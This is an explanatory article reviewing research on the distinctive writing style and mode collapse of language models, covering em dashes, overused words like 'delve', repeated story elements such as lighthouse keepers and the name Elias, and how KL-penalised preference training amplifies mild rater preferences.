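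Freeburg traces the habit of using em dashes to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which, for instance, a hyphen starts a list item and a number sign starts a heading. Much of the text on sites such as GitHub and Reddit uses it. According to this hypothesis, models learn from such text to mark the boundaries between units of meaning, and in ordinary prose, where they can't use headings or bullets, they use em dashes instead. Post-training then strengthens the habit in some models and weakens it in others.

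Forbidding formatting removed nearly all headings, bullets and bold type from every model's essays, but the essays by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still contained many em dashes. In another experiment that specifically banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words.

This is weak support. The instruction named headings and lists but not dashes, so one would expect dashes to survive it whatever their origin, as commas did. Markdown syntax uses hyphens, not em dashes, and Freeburg didn't count either in any training text. The only base model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and its assistant version produced none. That count is tiny, and it fell, while the change that needs explaining is an increase. As Freeburg acknowledges, the hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it attributes a high rate to post-training that strengthened the habit and a low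 rate to post-training that weakened it.

A single independent researcher did the study, and eight essays are too few to estimate how often people use em dashes. Other possible causes of the models' em dashes include nineteenth-century books in the training text and raters who find dashes sophisticated. The study's counts are more useful than its explanation, because they show that frequent em dashes aren't a general property of language models and that the rate can drop sharply between versions, as it did from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

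### Recent models and a catalogue of marks

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that slow readers down in conversations, coding sessions and school essays. They included more recent assistants, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. All nine newer models used more rare word sequences than people did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." Most also used longer stacks of nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator", and put related words further apart.

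The human texts for the essays were student essays on the same assignments. The human texts for conversation, which were film and television subtitles, and for coding, which were posts from a question-and-answer site, matched less closely. Clark and colleagues therefore added a second test that needs no human text. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of its meaning but replaces its wording. If a construction becomes rarer after this, the model had used it where another wording was available.

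Almost all the newer models' texts lost rare word pairs and inanimate subjects in this way. Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, but that can't fully explain the losses, because text from the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model changed little. Within the Olmo 3 family, the effects were larger in the assistant than in the base model, and largest in the version trained to reason at length.

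These results are also averages, and the average can fall back from one version to the next. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5, the version before it, on 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was clear in only eight of them.

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the reasons Wikipedia editors give for identifying text as AI-written, including bold type, curly quotation marks, headings in title case, parallel phrases and the "rule of three" (listing things in threes). These reasons are weaker evidence than counts because they don't show how often people write the same way. Counts do support some popular signs. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found more commas and dashes in AI-written persuasive texts than in human ones, along with less repetition of words and fewer inversions such as "Never have I seen".

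| Mark | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participial clauses | "evading Show's heavy blows" | Reinhart and colleagues: 2 to 5 times the human rate |
| Nominalisations | "development" | Nieth and colleagues: higher in nearly every case |
| Ornate vocabulary | "tapestry", "camaraderie" | Reinhart and colleagues: over 100 times the human rate in GPT-4o |
| Inanimate subjects with verbs for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | Clark and colleagues: all nine newer models |
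| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Clark and colleagues: most newer models |
| Little repetition of words | | Shan and colleagues: eight models, five genres |
| Em dashes | | Freeburg: above the human average in some models, below it in others |
| Rule of three, bold type, title case | | *Contextuality and Contradictions*: editors' judgements |

Other features are specific to one developer's models. Desai and colleagues asked the models that identified each text to explain their answers, and the explanations largely agreed. They linked GPT models to aphorisms, cautious claims and a missing comma before the "and" in a list. They linked Claude to dry wit, fair treatment of opposing views and dashes with a space on either side, and Gemini to stacked adjectives, stock phrases and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. The explanations may not reflect how the models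 actually identified the texts, but anyone can check the claims about punctuation by counting.

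## Do different models give the same answers?

Models with recognisably different styles can still choose the same subjects, examples and ideas. A model can also repeat itself without agreeing with other models. For example, if one model always answers "Name a tree" with "oak" and another always answers "pine", their answers never match. If both instead say "oak" 80% of the time and "pine" otherwise, any two answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether they come from the same model or different ones. We would have to ask people the same question to find out whether "oak" is also their usual answer.

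When a model's output concentrates on a few kinds of answer where people give many, researchers call it mode collapse.

### Asking one model repeatedly

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat themselves. They sent 1,100 requests to 20 assistants, repeating each request ten times at a temperature of 1. They wrote 100 of the requests themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the rest from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers counted as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier made this judgement and agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts of different answers are approximate.

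Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Smaller models often gave more. Google's open Gemma 2 models averaged 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, 6.74, but it scored lower than the smaller Gemma on a measure that also counts quality, so some of its variety came from worse answers.

For comparison, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 requests they had written. Their answers varied more than most of the models' answers did, even though all eight worked or studied at the same university. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. The paper prints five of GPT-4o's answers to that request, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, which none of the eight people chose.

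One person asked about cars ten times would probably name the same car each time, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Consistency may even be useful in a car recommendation, but it is a plain fault in a die roll. GPT-4o's five printed rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die all fell between 13 and 17. (People weren't very random either. Six of their eight rolls were 13 or higher, which a fair die gives only 40% of the time.)

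### Asking many models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also compared models with one another in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, and their main results cover 25 models. They used a neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. This score is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

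For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight models. If every model had its own kind of answer, the number would be one. According to Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, it would be about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. So different models' answers overlap a good deal, but answers from the same model are still more alike.

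The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Most of those pairs answer different requests, and any two sensible answers to the same request would score much higher. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used the original answers from 43 of the models to measure the similarity of pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. The convergence is therefore real, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same request.

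The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Plotted in two dimensions, the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had another model label what each answer compared time to, and found one dominant comparison and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the original 43 models and weaving in only 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 other models, most of them newer, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

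Neither paper compares these answers with human ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that mostly do the same could be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from paid online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Is the shared answer the usual human one?

One-word answers are easier to compare with human ones, because researchers can count exact matches and use surveys from before chatbots existed. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 96 categories, eight times each, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only". In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first ones American students wrote when listing members of the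 same categories around 2004. In these categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

| Category | Answer | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

Parikh gave each model one vote per category, because each student also counted once. The models and the students had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories, but 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had also written.

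The models also don't just choose the most common word. Their top answer was the one that occurs most often in general text, out of all the answers any model gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. When asked to "pick a word", they said "serendipity" 46% of the time, although 112 of the 122 words they gave are more common. Overall word frequency is a crude test, since a well-trained model should match what people write in answer to that particular request. The survey comes closer to testing this, but it covers one narrow group of people who had a slightly different task.

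The answers could also be typical of people in a way that one-word categories don't capture. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes on a public highlighting service. Models and readers alike favour certain sentence positions and lengths, so they subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone. This was the remaining overlap on a typical document, where each party picks 14 of 70 sentences:

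| Pair | Extra sentences in common |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 |
| Median pair of different models | 1.3 |
| Two readers | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with a rival company's model nearly as much as with itself. Part of the gap between models and readers comes from the method, which took each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Selecting the models' sentences the same way as the readers' halved the gap.

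No model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with each other. Readers differ so much that even the combined choice of all the other readers shares only 0.8 extra sentences with any one reader's choice. The best model reached 0.7, so the result is less of a failure than the paper's title suggests. Some models may therefore be close to the average reader in this task, but they lack the variety among readers.

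### Elias the lighthouse keeper

In fiction, the common answer is much further from what people write. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five slightly different requests for a story, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". They repeated each request 1,000 times per model, which produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3.

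Another model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models had used, ranked them by frequency and cut the list where the frequency dropped off. This left 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

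Hamilton and Mimno then searched for the source of these words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum. They also searched the fiction that a classifier picked out of the web text in OLMo 3's pretraining data, and the 78,958 stories in its post-training data. Here are some of the rates per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Reddit stories | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
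|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 12.7 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in the novels. All three names are more common in the post-training stories than in any of the other human or web collections, but still far less common than in the models' stories. Only 235 of the Reddit stories, or 0.09%, mention a lighthouse. OLMo's stories contain "lighthouse" about 190 times as often as the stories in its post-training data.

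Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% among the example answers, 8.0% among the chosen answers in preference training and 10.9% in the last stage, reinforcement learning. Much of the rest is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it is crude or sexual. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

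These counts are strong evidence that models don't tell the average human story. They also rule out the simplest alternative, that OLMo copies the most common kind of story in its post-training data. They don't establish where the lighthouses come from. Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain a model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. They could also inspect the data of only one of the four models, so any common source for all four is a guess.

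The comparison also leaves out context. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story say what it should be about, and the Reddit authors were responding to specific prompts too. "Write a story" with no further detail may be rare in the training data. If the few answers to it featured lighthouses, OLMo would be matching its data for that request. Counting the words only in answers to such requests would help settle this.

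A small experiment suggests how a few examples could have a large effect. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 requests and answers, including 30 metaphors. They then added a single metaphor for each of five topics and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its new metaphors. When the added metaphor was implausible, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to learn it.

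So a few training examples can have a large influence if they match what the base model already favours. It is unknown whether base models favour lighthouses, and the experiment covered only metaphors and one fairly small model. Still, it suggests that models from different developers may agree partly because their base models already favour the same answers. When Fortier and colleagues began the text with an assistant's typical opening, the base versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama most often compared time to a river, while the other two most often compared it to a thief.

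### Names that differ from model to model

Characters' names show the difference between a model repeating itself and models repeating one another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each request supplied five things that the story had to include. The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ named characters, this chance is

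$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 22 of 100 characters are named Elara and each of the others has a unique name, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (22 × 21)/(100 × 99), or 4.7%. When nothing was done to reduce repetition, the models averaged 7.3%, and a model's most common name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters.

The popularity of names in real life doesn't explain this. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the models' stories was among the five most common in the country's register of names. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but 16.6% of the models' characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of babies. Novelists don't name characters the way parents name children, so a register is a weaker comparison than the novels that Hamilton and Mimno used.

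The favourite name varied by model. In English, Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber, a name that few other models used. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B favoured Elias, and Qwen 3.6 35B favoured Elara. Pooling all the models' answers would therefore hide much of the repetition within each model.

### The same content in different words

The names also help explain how the models can be this similar even though a classifier can identify a model from its wording. Here are the rates per million words for each of the four models in the lighthouse study.

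| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

A reader could often guess the model from the hero's name alone, since a Mara almost certainly comes from GPT and an Elara from OLMo. The setting would help much less, because every model mentions lighthouses far more often than the novels do. Even GPT, which mentions them least, does so about 240 times as often.

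Two stories can have the same plot and setting but differ in enough small details, often dozens, for a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. The content also differs to some extent, since Sun and colleagues' classifier still did much better than chance when given only short summaries of the answers.

In Parikh's one-word answers, where there is no style to recognise, models from different developers differ mostly in their rarer choices. Nearly all models name the same few things first, but models from the same family share particular unusual answers more often than chance would explain. Of the 93 models with others from their family in the study, 56 had unusual answers most similar to those of a model in the same family. About 43 would be expected if models shared only a general tendency to give unusual answers.

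## Why does training on ratings change a model's style?

Base models use participial clauses and nominalisations at close to human rates, but their assistant versions don't, so post-training must change the style. One likely cause is preference training, which favours whatever raters choose, even if people rarely write that way.

### The reward model and the penalty

In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they will choose. The reward model gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Developers usually turn two scores into a prediction with the Bradley–Terry formula:

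$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than the other wins 62% of comparisons, and one that scores 1 higher wins 73%.

The developers then have the language model write answers, and they adjust it to raise the average score. On its own, this would eliminate variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the highest possible average comes from putting all the probability on the single best-scoring text. The model would then write only that text, even if the reward model were perfect.

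Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which has usually already learned from example answers. If $q_0$ is the starting model and $q$ is the new one, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the starting one, and the number $\beta$ sets how much it counts. To find the best possible $q$, write $r(y)$ as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The two sums then combine into one:

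$$-\beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the total of $q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all texts, and define a new distribution

$$q^*(y) = \frac{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective now equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise. So the best model is $q^*$, which multiplies each text's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues compare this to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, but has the same optimum.

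### How a mild preference takes over

Suppose writers use "look at" 60% of the time, "examine" 30% and "delve into" 10%, and the starting model matches them. Raters like formal wording a little, so the three phrases get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their total gives new shares of 28%, 38% and 34%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the share of "delve into" rises to 98%.

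These raters only mildly prefer "delve into" and would choose it over "look at" in 73% of comparisons. At the optimum, this preference becomes a near-certainty because the reward is in an exponent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If two answers start out equally probable and 80% of raters prefer the first, its probability at the optimum is 99.9999% when $\beta = 0.1$.

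A phrase's initial rarity is little protection. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out when a rarer answer with a higher reward draws level with a more common one:

$$\beta = \frac{r(\text{rare}) - r(\text{common})}{\ln q_0(\text{common}) - \ln q_0(\text{rare})}$$

"Look at" starts out six times as common as "delve into". If the reward for "delve into" is higher by 1, the two become equally common at $\beta = 1/\ln 6$, or about 0.56. At $\beta = 0.1$, they become equally common with a reward gap of only 0.18, which corresponds to raters choosing "delve into" 54.5% of the time.

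Unlike in this example, raters in real training judge whole answers, so a phrase gains only as much reward as it adds to the answer's overall score, and training often stops well before the optimum. The figures therefore show the direction of the change in style and how large it can be, but they don't predict how often a real model will write "delve into".

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it is typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting method that restores variety, call this typicality bias. They base it on psychological research that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. They model the reward as

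$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln q_0(y)$$

plus some noise. The first term is how good the answer really is, and the second is a bonus for being probable under the base model. If we put this reward into the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes an extra power of the starting probability:

$$q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. When $\alpha = \beta$, the power is 2, and 60/30/10 becomes 78/20/2, as it does at a temperature of 0.5. In the paper's example, a model asked for a joke about coffee gives the same pun five times, about a coffee that went to the police because it "got mugged".

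To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

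This is good evidence that raters tend to prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be easier to predict. The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain. The weight of 0.57 applies to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, that weight is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total, which gives a power of only 1.03 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.3 at $\beta = 0.01$.

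Typicality bias and a taste for formal wording have opposite effects. Here is how each affects the three phrases, alone and together, with the typicality bonus set to give a power of 2.

| What raters reward | "look at" | "examine" | "delve into" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Formal wording, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.09 |
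| Formal wording, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% | 0.10 |
| Typical wording | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.59 |
| Both, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Both, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.2% | 6% | 94% | 0.23 |

A preference for typical wording in the ratings makes the model converge on already common phrases, while a preference for formal wording gives it a distinctive style. Either preference reduces variety if it is strong enough. A weak preference for a rare phrase can increase variety by taking probability from the most common phrase, as it does at $\beta = 0.5$. The two preferences can also nearly cancel out, so a model may have learned from biased ratings even if its word frequencies resemble those of human text.

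Post-training does not necessarily make a model's output too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can be more varied than the text it should resemble, depending on the model and the dataset.

Typicality bias alone can't explain why a model would use "delve into" more often than "look at" in this example, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. But it can make a rare text common if that text is already more probable than any other single text. Suppose 2% of a base model's stories are one stock story about a lighthouse, and the other 98% are 980 different stories with 0.1% each. A power of 2 raises the lighthouse story's share to 29%, and a power of 3 raises it to 89%. This might be how models came to write so often about lighthouse keepers, if base models already produce one such story more often than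 any other.

### Why "delve"?

Two papers by Juzek and Ward are the most direct attempt to find out whether raters cause the overuse of particular words. In the first, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they identified 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts and that had become much more common in published ones. They then looked for the cause of the overuse.

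The training text seemed an unlikely source of the 21 words, because ChatGPT used them far more often than they appear in news, Wikipedia or scientific abstracts. A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 pointed to post-training. The researchers measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. The base model's scores were almost the same, at 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for the rewrites. The chat version's scores were 1.05 for the human abstracts and 0.89 for the rewrites. Any feature of ChatGPT's style could have caused that difference, not just the 21 words.

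Next, they asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one without. If models had learned these words from ratings, the raters should have preferred the abstracts that contained them. Overall, they slightly preferred the abstracts without them, by a margin that could easily be chance. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they clearly preferred the version without it, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The test was also biased against the words, because the researchers had made ChatGPT work them into abstracts where they might not fit.

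The second paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), improved both steps. Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the continuations. These are some of the rates per million words.

| Word | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
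| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The word "radar" is probably an accident, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the assistant stuck more closely to the subject. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier research had called overused. So these habits come mostly from post-training, at least in this model.

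For the new experiment, the assistant wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve", then paired versions of similar length to form 30 pairs in which one version had many of the assistant's favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. In 52.4% of these, participants preferred the version with more of the assistant's favoured words.

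If that small preference is real, it could be enough to change a model's style. At $\beta = 0.1$ it would multiply the odds of the wordier kind of abstract by 2.6, and at $\beta = 0.01$ by about 15,000. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for this and estimates the preference at 0.524, with a standard error of about 0.016. The paper calls this result highly significant, but it compares 0.524 with zero, when indifferent raters would score 0.5. The estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, so the difference could well be chance.

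The raters also didn't like every word. When the wordier version in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Yet the use of "nuanced" increased more than that of any other word between the base model and the assistant. Either these raters differ from the ones who shaped Llama, or something other than raters' preferences made the word more common.

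The change in style might instead come from the example answers used in training. Juzek and Ward consider them an unlikely cause, but Sun and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT dialogues suggests that they can shape much of a model's style. To separate the effect of examples from that of ratings, researchers would need to test the same model before and after preference training.

A popular theory is that the style comes from the raters' own English. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" might be more common in the English of African countries where companies hire raters, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward checked the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. "Delve"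 appeared 0.58 times per million words in medical abstracts from 2020, so we would expect only about three examples in a sample that size, even from a variety that used the word five times as often.

The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group of raters from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's taste. Or raters from any country may treat scholarly-sounding words as a sign of quality when they are in a hurry. Haste could also explain a preference for headings and bold type, which are quick to notice.

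Researchers have applied similar reasoning to grammar and rhetoric. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes emphatic self-correction, as in "It's not a tool. It's a partner," to marketing text on the web and to human ratings, which it says were "probably" the decisive cause. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference from research on words, since it does not compare base models with assistants.

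### When the judge is a model

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters. If post-training leads models to rate predictable writing higher, and their ratings are then used to train the next models, each generation could write more predictably than the last.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested the first part of this with two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. It used the base and post-trained versions as both writers and judges of very short stories. Post-training made the models' stories more predictable to the other family's base model, lowering surprise per token by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

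Each judge then read 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers asked which story was better and used the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" to estimate how much it favoured the more predictable story, with length held fixed. No post-trained judge's preference for predictable stories exceeded its base version's by as much as one percentage point. However, the study was small and could have missed an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

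Post-training also strengthened the judges' preference for longer stories when they were asked which story was "more creative", and on the whole it strengthened their preference for stories in a particular position. Both base models nearly always rated a story as more creative than the same words in random order. None of the post-trained judges did so reliably, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", all the post-trained judges reliably chose the story.

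The study therefore provides little evidence of a feedback loop that makes models ever more typical, though judges that increasingly prefer longer text could still push models to write at greater length. It covers only two small, older model families and ten story prompts. Every pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for the post-trained models' style could have masked a preference for unpredictable writing, or the reverse. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier studies in which fully trained judge models scored predictable text higher than people did and preferred a typical AI style. Those findings are compatible with theirs if base models already have this preference, and the OLMo-2 base model did slightly prefer predictable stories.

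### Does the penalty favour the majority?

Some researchers locate the problem in the mathematics of preference training, whatever the raters' tastes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a fair model would give each answer in proportion to how much people prefer it. If 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, it should suggest coffee 51% of the time. With two options, the optimum gives these odds instead:

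$$\frac{q^*(\text{coffee})}{q^*(\text{tea})} = \frac{q_0(\text{coffee})}{q_0(\text{tea})} \times \left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model is evenly split between tea and coffee, $\beta = 1$ gives the right proportions, but $\beta = 0.01$ gives coffee 98%. If the starting model suggests tea 90% of the time, $\beta = 1$ leaves coffee at 10%. The penalty therefore passes on the starting model's bias even when the reward model is perfect, and a small $\beta$ turns a slim majority into a nearly unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse.

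*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. The two papers use different baselines. The penalised optimum is biased relative to what raters want, but it is far more varied than the result of training with no penalty, and it gets closer to the starting model as $\beta$ rises. The penalty also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a bonus for variety alone, the small model OPT-1.3B failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with 7.2 under the usual penalty, and they had to restrict the method to plausible sentences.

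Matching raters' preferences wouldn't make a model write like people, either, because people may like a phrase in someone else's writing but seldom use it in their own. In the three-phrase example, Xiao and colleagues' ideal model would write "look at" 19% of the time, "examine" 31% and "delve into" 51%.

Another reply is that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes this from a proof that if the starting model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. The proof is correct, but it rules out only total collapse. At $\beta = 0.1$, "look at" is still possible in the three-phrase example, but it would appear about once in 3,700 uses, too rarely for a reader to notice.

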